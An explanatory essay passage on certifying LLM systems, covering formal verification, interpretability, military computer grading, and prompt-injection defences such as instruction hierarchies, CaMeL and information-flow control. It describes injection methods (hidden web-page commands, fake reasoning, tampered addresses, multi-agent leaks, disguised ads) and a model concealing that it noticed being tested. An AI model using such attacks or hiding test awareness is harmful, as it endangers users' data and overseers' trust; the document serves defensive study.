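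The team started from the libraries' fuzz tests, small programs that pass arbitrary data to a library. As EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports, the team proved that 239 of these programs exit normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could not have established this. OpenNET's *Anthropic Develops a Technique for Formally Verifying Existing Software with AI* (2026, in Russian) puts the total length of the proofs at about 180 million lines, with some 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions.

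The guarantee applies only to the parts of each library that the tests call, in single-threaded programs (which do one thing at a time), on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor, a type of chip that few personal computers use. A library that gives a wrong answer but exits normally still satisfies the theorem. OpenNET reports one stronger result, Claude's proof that the Linux kernel's version of the compression program zlib follows the published specification of the data format.

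The same project also supports the complexity argument. While working on the proofs, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Schneier and Anderson were therefore right about the software as it stood, but it didn't have to stay that way, and changing it is quickly getting easier. A week after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof about an entire Linux program on x86, the processor type in most PCs and servers. Experts guided AI models through the work. The proof covers the finished machine code, so it doesn't depend on the compiler being correct.

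Software can be unsafe even when the proof of its correctness is valid. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a memory error found by fuzzing a verified implementation of zlib. The error was in Lean's runtime, the support code that any program written in the Lean language needs to run. The proof assumed that this code was correct.

The specification can also be wrong. Symbolic Software (2026), in a public dispute with the company Cryspen, examined Cryspen's verified library for ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on encryption keys. By its account, the formal specification had computed a different function from the official US standard since August 2024, so a complete proof would only have shown that the code matched the incorrect specification. The project had also set the proof checker to accept this module without a proof, while its status file listed the module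 as verified. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) conclude in *The proof is in the spec* that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification, the model of the environment and the assumptions.

Larger systems need longer proofs, but AI can write long proofs, so size alone doesn't mean a system must have an exploitable flaw. The libraries were also suited to proof because "does not crash" is a precise requirement that fits almost any program, and because their code had a structure that a prover could follow step by step.

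### Does an LLM have a specification or a readable design?

In one sense an LLM is simpler than Windows, because the program that runs it is short and mostly multiplies and adds numbers in a fixed order. Somebody could verify that program with the methods just described, and the proof would guarantee that the computer does the arithmetic correctly. But the arithmetic is also correct during a jailbreak. The flaw lies in the billions of numbers that training produced. A proof that those numbers can't produce a certain behaviour would need a specification of that behaviour, and nobody has one for harmful text in general.

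The numbers don't have a readable design either. A programmer divides a program into functions with names and purposes, and a proof can usually follow that division, but training leaves no such plan. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which parts of a network do what. If they succeeded completely, a certifier could perhaps reason about a model the way Claude reasoned about libexpat.

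The largest interpretability efforts have become less ambitious. For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully. In December, Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) announced that the team now concentrates on work likely to help safety within about 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and partial insight is now urgently needed. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only its written reasoning may miss more. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

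Others still want the full account. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that this goal has been written off too early and points to progress in isolating small circuits, groups of connected parts that perform one task. The most optimistic case comes from Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), written at the interpretability company Goodfire. Many researchers had believed that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron, the basic unit of a network, which would make neurons nearly useless as a guide to how a network works. In 2023 a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of a model's neurons, even on its most generous measure. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a Chinese model with published weights, used better tools and suggest that roughly 90% of the neuron responses have one main job and another 7% have two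 related ones. The remaining 2 to 4% are still unexplained. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages shift with the definition of "one job".

Even if the hypothesis is right, a label on every neuron would be a little like a comment on every line of a program, and Brian had the full source code of Windows but no list of its bugs. A certificate depends on how the parts behave together on inputs that nobody has tried. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that researchers took up this work partly to predict bad behaviour before anyone ran into it, including behaviour in situations unlike the training data. That is why testingthewaters asks which prompts the neuron studies used.

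The unexplained remainder is also a bigger problem for security than for science. The same post cites a Goodfire result in which removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations (the values that neurons produce) raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. A scientist can reasonably treat the other 8% as most of the explanation, but an attacker can search for the rare inputs on which the discarded 92% matters, and a certificate would have to cover those inputs too.

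The tools that are advancing fastest are not presented as complete. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe activations in words and a second copy to reconstruct the activations from the description. If the reconstruction is close, the description probably captured something real, although training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the method revealed cases where the model had detected that it was being tested but didn't mention it.

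This is useful evidence, and a monitor that reads activations might catch a jailbreak that a text filter misses. But each description covers only the input that produced those activations, so even a million descriptions would cover only a sample of possible inputs. Anthropic already runs monitors built on such tools, but Lindsey writes that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

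## What does the comparison with government systems show?

If every large, complicated system has an exploitable flaw, governments should have many. They run some of the world's largest computer systems, and a government is itself a large system of laws and people. Yet agencies keep using their computers, and citizens keep relying on courts and tax offices. Perhaps an LLM system could also be useful without being certified flawless.

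### Grading trustworthy computers

In the late 1960s, the US military wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The Military Airlift Command, for example, mostly flew unclassified cargo but occasionally ran a secret mission with the same aircraft and crews. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) recounts that a task force of experts concluded in 1970 that, with the technology of the time, a computer holding secret data could not safely serve uncleared users. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) reports that by 1972 "tiger teams" had tried to get around the security controls of existing systems and succeeded every time.

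The best-known of these penetration studies targeted Multics, then the most secure operating system on the market. In *Thirty Years Later*, Karger and Schell (2002) look back on their attack for the US Air Force. They broke into a development machine at MIT and planted a trap door, a hidden way past the controls, which the manufacturer, Honeywell, unknowingly shipped to the Pentagon. They had made the trap door harmless, and their 1974 report hinted at it, but nobody found it for about another year. It was discovered during a security audit at General Motors because it returned an odd error. Honeywell also issued a press release falsely stating that the problems the Air Force had found were all fixed and that the Air Force now "certified" Multics.

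A panel led by the consultant James P. Anderson had already proposed moving an operating system's security functions into a core small enough to test completely. The core would check every attempt to access data and would protect itself from tampering. Ross Anderson later expected market pressure to work against this approach.

In 1983 the Department of Defense turned these ideas into grades for commercial products in the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, commonly called the Orange Book. The table outlines the grades and gives evaluation counts, which are sums of Lipner's yearly figures and include repeat evaluations of the same product.

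| Class | Main requirement | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users can control access to their own files | 1 |
| C2 | Finer access control, plus records of who did what | 32 |
| B1 | The system enforces labels such as "secret", and users can't override them | 28 |
| B2 | A formal model of the security policy | 6 |
| B3 | A convincing argument that the design fits the model | 5 |
| A1 | A proof, made with approved software, that the design fits the model | 4 |

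Even A1 required a proof only about the design, not about the code that ran on the machine, so it was not an absolute certificate. Boyer and Moore, two specialists in automated proof, called this a "travesty of mathematical proof". Peter Neumann, another specialist, defended it, arguing that a proof about code was irrelevant if the specification was wrong, and that the vendor would be three or four versions ahead by the time anyone had proved everything.

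Designers also had to tolerate some leaks. For example, a program with access to secrets can signal to another program by keeping the processor busy until a particular time, and the other program can get the message by checking the clock. Blocking every such channel slowed the computer too much for its legitimate users, so one influential project settled for limiting the channels to "acceptable bandwidths".

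### What the highest grade cost

The LOCK project, which aimed to meet or exceed A1, cost about $23 million between 1987 and 1992, according to *Cost Profile of a Highly Assured, Secure Operating System* (Smith, 2001). The formal specifications and proofs took 37,581 hours, or roughly 19 years of full-time work for one person, and added 58% to the cost of developing the security-critical software.

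The formal work uncovered 68% of the security flaws that the team detected in LOCK's critical mechanisms. But when the team turned LOCK into a product for military email, only 14% of all the flaws it detected, including ordinary bugs, were of a type that formal methods could reveal. Smith (2013) recalled in *TCSEC* that the team did its proofs and shipped the product but never completed an A1 evaluation.

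Others struggled to sell what they had built. Honeywell's SCOMP, the first system to reach A1, originally sold fewer than 30 copies and never broke even. Blacker, a set of devices for securing a defence network, spent five years in evaluation. Digital Equipment Corporation started planning a secure core for its VAX computers in 1981 and tested it with customers in 1989. By then, many buyers had moved from shared computers to workstations. Lipner, the responsible manager, judged that too few people would buy it, and the company cancelled it. MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle in which evaluation made secure products late and expensive, buyers chose newer and less secure ones, and the small market pushed prices up further.

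The labor required for proofs is the most outdated part of this history. In one of the few early projects to finish a proof about code, specialists verified two to six lines per working day. At that rate, one specialist would have needed between 77 and 232 years to verify LOCK's 115,887 lines of security-critical code. Claude has since produced proofs for 123 libraries, so a lack of specialists is now a much weaker reason not to attempt such proofs.

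The specification would have been impractical even if proofs had been cheaper. Bell–LaPadula, the standard model of military secrecy, forbids a program to read data above its own level or write data to a lower one. This stops a malicious program from copying secrets into a public file, but it also stops a program running at the secret level from sending an unclassified reply. The Naval Research Laboratory found that a system based on the model was almost unusable for military email. Designers could make exceptions for trusted programs, but each exception weakened the guarantee. An LLM email assistant has the same difficulty because its job is to read private mail and then write to outsiders.

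In 1985 John McLean of the same laboratory described an imaginary "System Z", which responds to any request by moving every file and user to the lowest security level. McLean claimed that the model's basic security theorem still held for it. Specialists disputed whether this refuted the model, but it shows the danger of trusting a theorem without checking what it leaves out.

Evaluators and vendors also argued about what terms in the Orange Book meant, such as whether a channel between two programs counted as a "named object". One entry in their online forum defined "security relevant" as anything the evaluators felt might be relevant. Experts disagreed this much about files and programs, so certifiers of LLM systems should expect worse disputes over what counts as "harmful".

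### From grades to signatures

At the end of the 1990s an international scheme, the Common Criteria, replaced the Orange Book. In the US version, a vendor described its product's security functions, and an accredited laboratory checked those claims. GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006), a review by Congress's audit office, repeats an official warning that a product's place on the approved list "does not by itself mean that it is secure". A vendor could even drop a feature from the evaluation after the laboratory found a flaw in it. Orange Book ratings had also excluded inconvenient parts. As of 1996, the C2 rating of Microsoft's Windows NT applied only to computers that had no network connection and had their floppy drives disabled.

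The evaluations did improve products. Officials told GAO that laboratories found flaws in nearly all of the products, which needed two or three fixes on average. But 10 of the 18 agencies that had bought evaluated products complained that the list of such products didn't have the latest versions. A Cisco manager quoted in Nextgov's *GAO* (2006) put the usual wait at 10 to 18 months. An AI company may replace its model several times in that period.

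It is harder to say whether evaluation made buyers safer. Lipner, an experienced insider, judged that evaluated products "fared no better under attack than any others". The programme could not confirm or refute this because it had never collected figures on flaws and fixes. In 2014 the American scheme stopped broad evaluations of operating systems, on the grounds that the benefit didn't justify the cost, and kept only narrow tests of specified features.

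Product certificates were always only part of the government's approach. Before an agency runs a computer system, a senior official must sign an authorization to operate. NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018) describes the steps. Assessors check whether the security controls work and list the deficiencies. The system's owner fixes some of them and may dispute others in an addendum, but can't alter the original findings. The official then reads the file and decides whether the agency can accept the remaining deficiencies.

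The official who signs decides to "explicitly accept the risk" to the agency, individuals, other organizations and the nation, according to NIST's glossary entry *Authorization*. The signature does not declare the system free of flaws. So when the US government asked in 2026 for a model that could not be jailbroken, it asked for more than it requires of its own computers.

### The breach at the Office of Personnel Management

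The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) keeps the US government's staff records and, in 2014, ran most of its background checks. In November of that year, OPM's inspector general reported that 11 major systems were running without a valid authorization, which NIST requires for a system to continue operating. The inspector general recommended that the director consider shutting them down, but the agency kept them running.

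Intruders using a contractor's login details had already copied the background investigation files that summer, and they went on to take personnel records and fingerprints. In all, they obtained background-check data on 21.5 million people and the fingerprints of 5.6 million. The agency discovered the theft in April 2015, and US officials linked the intruders to China.

The assessment behind the missing forms might have stopped someone with a stolen password if it had led the agency to require a second proof of identity at login, but a signature alone would not have. After the breach, the White House gave all agencies 30 days to tighten their basic security, including logins. The director resigned. The government offered the victims identity protection and set up a new bureau for background checks, but it did not conclude that agencies should stop keeping records on computers.

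The OPM case supports a modest version of the comparison. A government can choose to run systems it knows are imperfect, and it can recover from a disaster. But accepting a risk is reasonable only if someone has examined the risk, has the authority to refuse it, and is accountable for the result. Nobody turned off OPM's systems despite the warnings.

### Loopholes, officials and Gödel's constitution

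Governments also have exploitable flaws that don't involve computers. Schneier's book *A Hacker's Mind* (2023) extends the idea of hacking to tax codes, elections and financial rules, where a hack is a clever use of a system that its rules allow but its designers didn't intend, at somebody else's expense. For example, companies such as Google used the "Double Irish" to legally move profits through two Irish companies to a tax haven. Although the flaw was widely known, Ireland didn't close the arrangement to newcomers until 2015, and existing users could keep using it until the end of 2020.

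The most famous supposed flaw is in the US Constitution. While preparing for his citizenship hearing in December 1947, the logician Kurt Gödel found what he believed was a legal way for the US to become a dictatorship. His friend Oskar Morgenstern, an economist, went with him to the hearing and later wrote an account of it. When the judge remarked that such a thing could not happen in America, Gödel replied that he could prove that it could, and the judge changed the subject.

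In his account, Morgenstern doesn't explain the flaw, and there is no known record of Gödel's argument. A popular guess is that the article on amendments can be used to amend itself, so a majority large enough to change the Constitution could first make further changes easier. That would be a real gap in the text. The story is unrelated to the incompleteness theorems that made Gödel famous, so it doesn't prove that every set of laws contains a loophole.

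If Gödel was right, the US Constitution has had this flaw since the 18th century, and nobody has used it to install a dictator. The text is only part of the protection. A would-be dictator also needs legislators, judges, soldiers and voters to cooperate, and many of them would refuse an order even if it were technically legal.

Less dramatic failures are common. Officials take bribes, and fraudsters deceive them with forged documents. Governments limit the damage by dividing powers, so that the person who approves a payment is not the one who audits it. Courts hear appeals, police pursue offenders, and legislatures amend bad laws. *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth*, an essay from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, gives the example of unemployment insurance. Someone who wants to defraud it on a large scale must buy fake identities, forge pay stubs and keep ahead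 of investigators, which may cost more than the fraud brings in. The essay argues that AI developers should likewise make attacks difficult and expensive, since they can't rule them out.

### How well does the comparison fit an LLM system?

A benefits clerk will probably be suspicious by the third story from the same fraudster, but a model normally starts each conversation with no memory of the last one, so an attacker can revise a failed story and try again. The attacker can also practice out of the victim's sight. Karger and Schell rehearsed on a duplicate Multics machine in New York State before they attacked the one at MIT, which left the defenders little to notice. Similarly, someone who wants to attack a company's email assistant can often buy access to the same assistant and rehearse there. The provider may still see the attempts in its logs, unless the attacker has a copy of the weights.

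Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* that defenders can't stay ahead while new attacks are far easier to create than new defences. They cite a simple phrase that, for 22 months, got OpenAI's models to disregard their system prompts. One such flaw can affect many systems, because an attack that works on one copy of a model will usually work on the others. Officials vary more, so a bribe that works on one may fail on another who has different debts and a different conscience. Windows computers also share flaws, so in this respect LLM systems are more like government computers than government officials.

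Shared flaws also weaken the separation of powers. If one copy of a model proposes a payment and another copy approves it, an attack that fools the first can fool the second, like a clerk and an auditor who believe the same lies. The approver should be a person, ordinary software with a fixed rule, or at least a very different model.

Punishment also works differently for a model than for a clerk. A clerk who could lose a job over a bad payment has a reason to call and check first. A model has no job to lose, and although developers can train it to be more careful after it is deceived, that is closer to repair than to deterrence. The attacker can still go to prison, but only if found. ARI concedes in its essay that layers of AI safeguards raise the difficulty and cost of an attack without raising the risk of punishment.

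In other ways a model is easier to supervise than an official. A company can log everything the model reads and writes, replay a failed conversation exactly, and test a new version on millions of attacks before anyone relies on it. A government can't test its officials on that scale. When a company hosts the model, a working fix reaches every user at once, whereas retraining a civil service takes years. The tests are still limited, partly because a model may detect that it is being tested, as Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes did.

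The comparison is weakest where nobody can undo the harm. A tax office can recover a refund and a court can release a prisoner, but OPM could not replace anyone's fingerprints, and an AI company cannot take back instructions for a weapon. Governments are much less tolerant of flaws in such cases. Williams-King and colleagues cite figures for a 400,000-line program on which NASA spent about $30 million a year to keep the error rate at 0.01 bugs per thousand lines, or about four bugs in total. Ordinary professional code of that length would have between 6,000 and 20,000.

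An LLM system that sorts CVs or drafts replies could therefore reasonably run under something like an authorization to operate, provided that a person can reverse its mistakes. But flaws in government systems are a poor excuse for accepting flaws in an LLM system that could help someone build a biological weapon. Accountability also differs, because an agency official who accepts a risk on behalf of the nation answers, at least indirectly, to elected politicians, while a manager at an AI company who accepts the same risk answers mainly to the company.

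## Can prompt injection be designed out, as SQL injection was?

Software engineers have sometimes eliminated nearly a whole type of flaw, as they did with SQL injection, the database attack after which Willison named prompt injection. In both attacks, text that should only be data is treated as a command. If the fix for SQL injection also worked on LLMs, a certifier could rule out prompt injection without knowing every attack in advance.

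### Commands and data in a database

SQL is the language in which programs send commands to most databases. Suppose a library's website lets visitors search for books by author. When a visitor types "Austen", the website sends the database this query:

```
SELECT title FROM books WHERE author = 'Austen'
```

A careless programmer builds the query by pasting the visitor's text between the quotation marks. This fails when someone types "O'Brien". The apostrophe ends the quotation early, so the database reads "Brien" as part of the command and returns an error. An attacker can type an apostrophe on purpose and follow it with text that forms a valid command, such as one that lists every borrower's address.

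A parameterised query prevents this with a placeholder:

```
SELECT title FROM books WHERE author = ?
```

The website sends this query first. After the database has interpreted it, the website sends the visitor's text separately, so the database can only compare that text with the names in the author column. If a visitor types a complete SQL command, the database searches for an author with that name.

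The method works for every possible input, without anyone having to recognise an attack. SQL injection is almost 30 years old. According to David C, it peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites, because a decade of breaches led to better habits and safer defaults.

### The confusable deputy

David C argued in a December 2025 article for the National Cyber Security Centre that prompt injection will probably never have a cure like the one for SQL injection. A database handles commands and stored values differently, but an LLM only predicts the next token and has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. The usual safeguards, such as marking fetched text as data, are attempts to add that distinction.

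David C suggests treating an LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that a user with fewer permissions tricks into using its permissions for them. The standard example is a compiler on a shared computer. It could write to the folder that held the billing records because it kept its usage statistics there. A user who couldn't write to that folder had the compiler save output under the billing file's name, which overwrote the records.

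Designers can fix the compiler with capabilities, which are permissions that travel with a request. A user who wants output in a certain file must pass along the right to write to it, so someone without the right to change the billing file can't get the compiler to change it. An email assistant is also a deputy, since it holds its user's permission to send mail and a stranger's message may get it to use that permission. David C doubts that anyone can reliably stop the confusion inside the model, and advises limiting the damage with ordinary software, distrusting products that claim to "stop" prompt injection, and considering not using an LLM where the remaining risk is too high.

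The argument from next-token prediction is strong but not conclusive. Mathematical theorems about filters are a separate matter. People also hear orders and quotations through the same ears, and they usually tell them apart. A neural network could in principle learn to do the same, so it is worth measuring whether existing models have learned it.

### Role confusion

Developers help models distinguish sources by putting tags around each part of a conversation to mark its role: system prompt, user message, the model's own reasoning, its reply, or tool output. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether these tags determine how a model represents the text inside them.

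They took ordinary passages from the web and wrapped each one in each of the five kinds of tag in turn. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal values, to tell which tag surrounded a passage. Because the same passages appeared in every kind of tag, the probe could learn only the trace that the tags left in the network.

They next applied the probe to a conversation about gardening. With the correct tags, the probe gave the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The average was 83% with all the tags removed, and 85% with the whole conversation wrapped in user tags, which marked every word as the user's. The style of the text had produced the same internal trace as the tag.

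The same thing happened with the kind of text that matters for prompt injection. The team relabelled users' messages from 200 real conversations as tool output. Across four models with published weights, the probe still gave the messages a 76% to 88% probability of being user text, and never more than a 20% probability of being tool output.

This confusion predicted whether attacks would work. In 1,000 attempts, the team hid the same command in a web page and varied only the text around it, which sometimes stated that the command came from the user. When the attempts were grouped by how strongly the probe rated the command as user text, the agent obeyed 2% of the time in the lowest group and 70% in the highest. In a related attack, the team added fake reasoning in the model's own style to forbidden requests. Absurd reasons worked about as well as plausible ones, but the success rate fell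 from 61% to 10% when another LLM reworded the fake reasoning in a different style and kept the argument.

Rewording a text can change more than its apparent source, so these experiments don't prove that role confusion explains every successful injection. The probes also covered only four models of moderate size. Still, the results support David C's view of current models. A placeholder in SQL determines how the database handles the text, whereas a role tag is only one of several cues to the text's source, and an attacker can supply the others.

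### Training models to rank instructions

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compared an LLM application to a computer on which every program runs with the full powers of the operating system. Computer designers solved that problem with levels of privilege. The paper proposed training models to apply similar levels, so that when instructions conflict, the model defers to the source with more authority.

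The training uses artificial conflicts. For example, the system prompt says to answer in French, and a web page says to answer in German. The developers reward the French answer, and over many such examples the model becomes less likely to follow the web page. The first version had three priority levels and used GPT-3.5. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the method to five levels and penalises violations of higher-ranked rules more heavily.

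This makes attacks harder. When Ye and colleagues tested models as agents, ordinary injections without added fake reasoning succeeded in at most 2% of attempts against all but one model. But like refusal training, this method only makes the model tend to behave as trained. That tendency extends to cases the network handles much like the training examples, and nobody can list those cases.

A model can also do well in training for the wrong reason. It may have learned to track where text came from, or it may have learned what typical attacks look like, and both produce the same good score until someone invents a new attack. Ye and colleagues think current models have mostly learned what typical attacks look like. Even when this works, a model that has become suspicious of every request to upload a file will sometimes refuse its own user.

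Security engineers are used to stricter standards than a 99% detection rate. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) calls that rate a failing grade. A website that blocked only 99% of SQL injections would soon be compromised.

### Putting the boundary outside the model

The strongest reply to David C is that the software around the model can provide the guarantee, even though the model is confusable. Willison described an early version of this approach, the dual LLM pattern, in 2023. A planner, which he calls the privileged LLM, receives the user's request and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. A reader, the quarantined LLM, processes that text but has no tools. The planner refers to the reader's results by name, without seeing their contents.

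In 2025 Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich found that in this design, a planted instruction could still change what was in the envelope. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can make the reader return the attacker's address, and the planner will send the document there without seeing the address. Debenedetti's team closed this gap with a system called CaMeL, short for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning".

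CaMeL therefore also tracks where each piece of data came from. Here is how it handles a request to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting:

1. The planner sees the request and a description of the tools, but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the language Python: fetch the latest email, have the reader find Bob's address in it, and send the reminder to that address.
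2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and labels it as coming from an outsider.
3. The reader looks through the email. It must return something in the form of an email address. If the email contains an order to forward the whole mailbox, the reader has no tool to do it with. The worst it can do is return the wrong address.
4. The interpreter labels the address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
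5. Before sending, the interpreter checks a rule for the mail tool. If the recipient is on a list the user trusts, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the user has to approve the address.

If the user carelessly approves an attacker's address, the attacker receives a meeting reminder but not the emails in the mailbox, because no step of the program forwards them.

Security engineers call this property control-flow integrity, which means that only trusted text determines which actions the program can contain and in what order. It resembles a parameterised query in that the planner's program is the command and untrusted text can only fill the gaps. The rules on data then limit what may go into each gap. The labels are capabilities, much like those that fixed the compiler, and record where a value came from and who may read it.

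Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built a related system at Microsoft called FIDES. It labels all data on two scales, trusted or untrusted and public or secret. Anything computed from two pieces of data gets the stricter label on each scale:

label(result) = label(*a*) ⊔ label(*b*)

Here ⊔ means "the stricter of the two". A summary of a secret report and a public web page is therefore secret and untrusted, and a rule can forbid the agent from emailing it outside the company or using it to choose a payment. The AgentDojo benchmark gives agents 97 harmless tasks in banking, travel, workplace chat and office work, and plants instructions in what they read. FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo when it had suitable rules, but every design the team tested, including FIDES, let some attacks through without them.

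### The cost in completed tasks

A design that separates planning from reading struggles when the right actions depend on the text. Costa and colleagues define this precisely. Let *D* be the set of situations in which the agent might find itself, and *S*(*d*) the set of action sequences that solve the task in situation *d*. A task is data-independent if

⋂ *S*(*d*) ≠ ∅, taken over all *d* in *D*

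which means that at least one sequence of actions works whatever the data turn out to be. "Send today's schedule to my boss" is data-independent if the planner can pass the schedule along unread. "Do the tasks on my to-do list" is not, because the planner can't choose the right tools without knowing what is on the list.

Such open requests are also the most dangerous ones for other designs. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested attacks against ten different agent defences and found that they succeeded much more often when the user left the choice of action to the content, as in the earlier request to do whatever a landlord's email asks. Such a request tells the agent to follow instructions in the content, which is very close to asking for a prompt injection.

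The rules on data cost still more. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, alongside their own agent Randori. With OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the model, they got these results:

| System | Harmless tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL without rules on data | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL with rules on data | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
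| Randori | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |

The test is small, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the rules clearly block many things users want. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a similar result on all of AgentDojo. An adapted version of CaMeL blocked all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks, compared with 59 for the SecureClaw system. Both comparisons come from people with a competing design. Letting the system ask the user would allow it to complete some of the blocked tasks, but users would have to answer more questions.

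Better models reduce part of the performance loss from CaMeL. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on multi-step professional tasks, without rules on data flow. It lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Stronger models write better plans, but a better plan doesn't help when the task itself requires a data flow that the rules forbid.

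The zeros in these tests are weaker evidence than they look. In the same study, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, so a zero may only mean that the benchmark's attacks are old. The case for CaMeL rests on its structure, which doesn't depend on which attacks are tested.

### Leaks and repairs

The design has to be correct, though, and CaMeL came without a formal proof. Garby and colleagues found ways for secrets to leak past its labels. CaMeL labels a variable as secret when a secret causes the program to change it, but not when a secret causes the program to leave it unchanged. For example, a variable might start as "yes" and change to "no" only if a secret account balance is low. If the balance is high, the variable stays "yes" and CaMeL still treats it as public, so anyone who can read it learns that the balance is high. Researchers have known about this kind of leak for decades.

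CaMeL can also leak secrets when it retries a failed plan, because the retry code lies outside the part of the system that tracks labels. Whether a rule blocks a plan can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal the answer to one yes-or-no question about it, and enough attempts reveal the whole secret.

One proposed remedy is LLMbda, a small programming language in which every value carries a label and every step passes labels on. A theorem verified with the proof checker Lean establishes that changing a secret can't change the probabilities of public results, and that changing untrusted data can't change the probabilities of trusted results, except by affecting whether the program finishes. The theorem covers every program in the language, including those an LLM writes at run time.

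Some tasks need an exception that lets the agent act on untrusted data, such as paying a bill when the amount is in a file. LLMbda has an explicit command for accepting such data, and Randori's planner must decide to use it before reading anything from outside. Both successful attacks on Randori used such an exception. The user had asked the agent to pay as a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file. When the team removed the command, the agent resisted this attack but completed fewer tasks.

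Combining safe agents can also create an unsafe system. Companies increasingly have one agent delegate work to others. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a group of three agents, each using CaMeL. The first fetched job applications from a database, the second summarised them, and the third sent the summary to a colleague. A planted instruction survived in the summary, which the second agent pasted into its request to the third. The third agent's planner treats such requests as coming from its user, so the agent also emailed the applicants' data to an outside address.

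This is SQL injection with an agent in place of the database, and the fix works like a parameterised query. In the improved version, multi-CaMeL, one agent calls another with a message and a separate set of variables. Only the message reaches the second agent's planner, and the interpreter rejects any message that contains data from a tool. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attack success rates averaged 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0% with multi-CaMeL.

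Other successors check more or attempt harder tasks. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) translates the planner's program into a diagram of all the states the program can reach. Before the agent acts, the diagram is tested by a model checker, a tool that searches such diagrams exhaustively. The rules it checks can cover the whole task, such as "never disconnect a computer without approval" or "close every ticket you open". If a plan breaks a rule, the planner receives the offending sequence of steps and can write a new plan.

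*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that look at a screen and click. The plan has to cover what might appear on the screen, so it typically contains about 40 branches, such as what to do if a website shows a cookie notice. The system kept up to 57% of the unprotected agent's performance with five attempts at each task, and 28% with one attempt. An attacker can't add a new action to the plan but can still influence which branch the agent takes. The team did this by making an advertisement look like a cookie notice, and the agent clicked it.

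### Simpler limits on what an agent may combine

Developers can also avoid the problem by building less general agents. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees with the current kind of language model. They describe six restricted designs, including the dual LLM pattern and CaMeL's approach. In the simplest, the agent only picks actions from a fixed list and never reads the results. A customer service bot of this kind might show the last order or open the password page. Another design gives each document to a separate LLM that may return only a yes or no. If a recruiter used it to sort CVs, an instruction hidden in one CV could change the answer for that CV but not for any other.

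Willison warns against giving an agent the "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and external communication. An agent with all three can read a secret, follow an attacker's instructions and send the secret to the attacker. Removing any one of the three prevents this theft. A research agent may browse the whole web if it has no access to private files. An agent that reads private files and strangers' emails is much safer if it can't send data out, which is the idea behind OpenAI's Lockdown Mode. External communication includes indirect routes, such as a link in the agent's answer that carries data in its address.

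Meta's Agents Rule of Two, which Willison discussed in November 2025, also covers harmful actions other than theft. Without human supervision, an agent may have at most two of three things: untrusted input, access to private data or sensitive systems, and the power to change things or communicate externally. David C reports a simpler rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When an LLM processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A company's assistant that has just read a stranger's email could then do only what the company would let the stranger do.

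A certifier can check such rules by reviewing an agent's tools and permissions, without testing the model. But people want an email assistant because it combines access to private data, access to strangers' messages and the ability to reply. Its developers must give up one of these, make the assistant ask the user before risky steps, or separate the parts that read from the parts that act, as CaMeL does.

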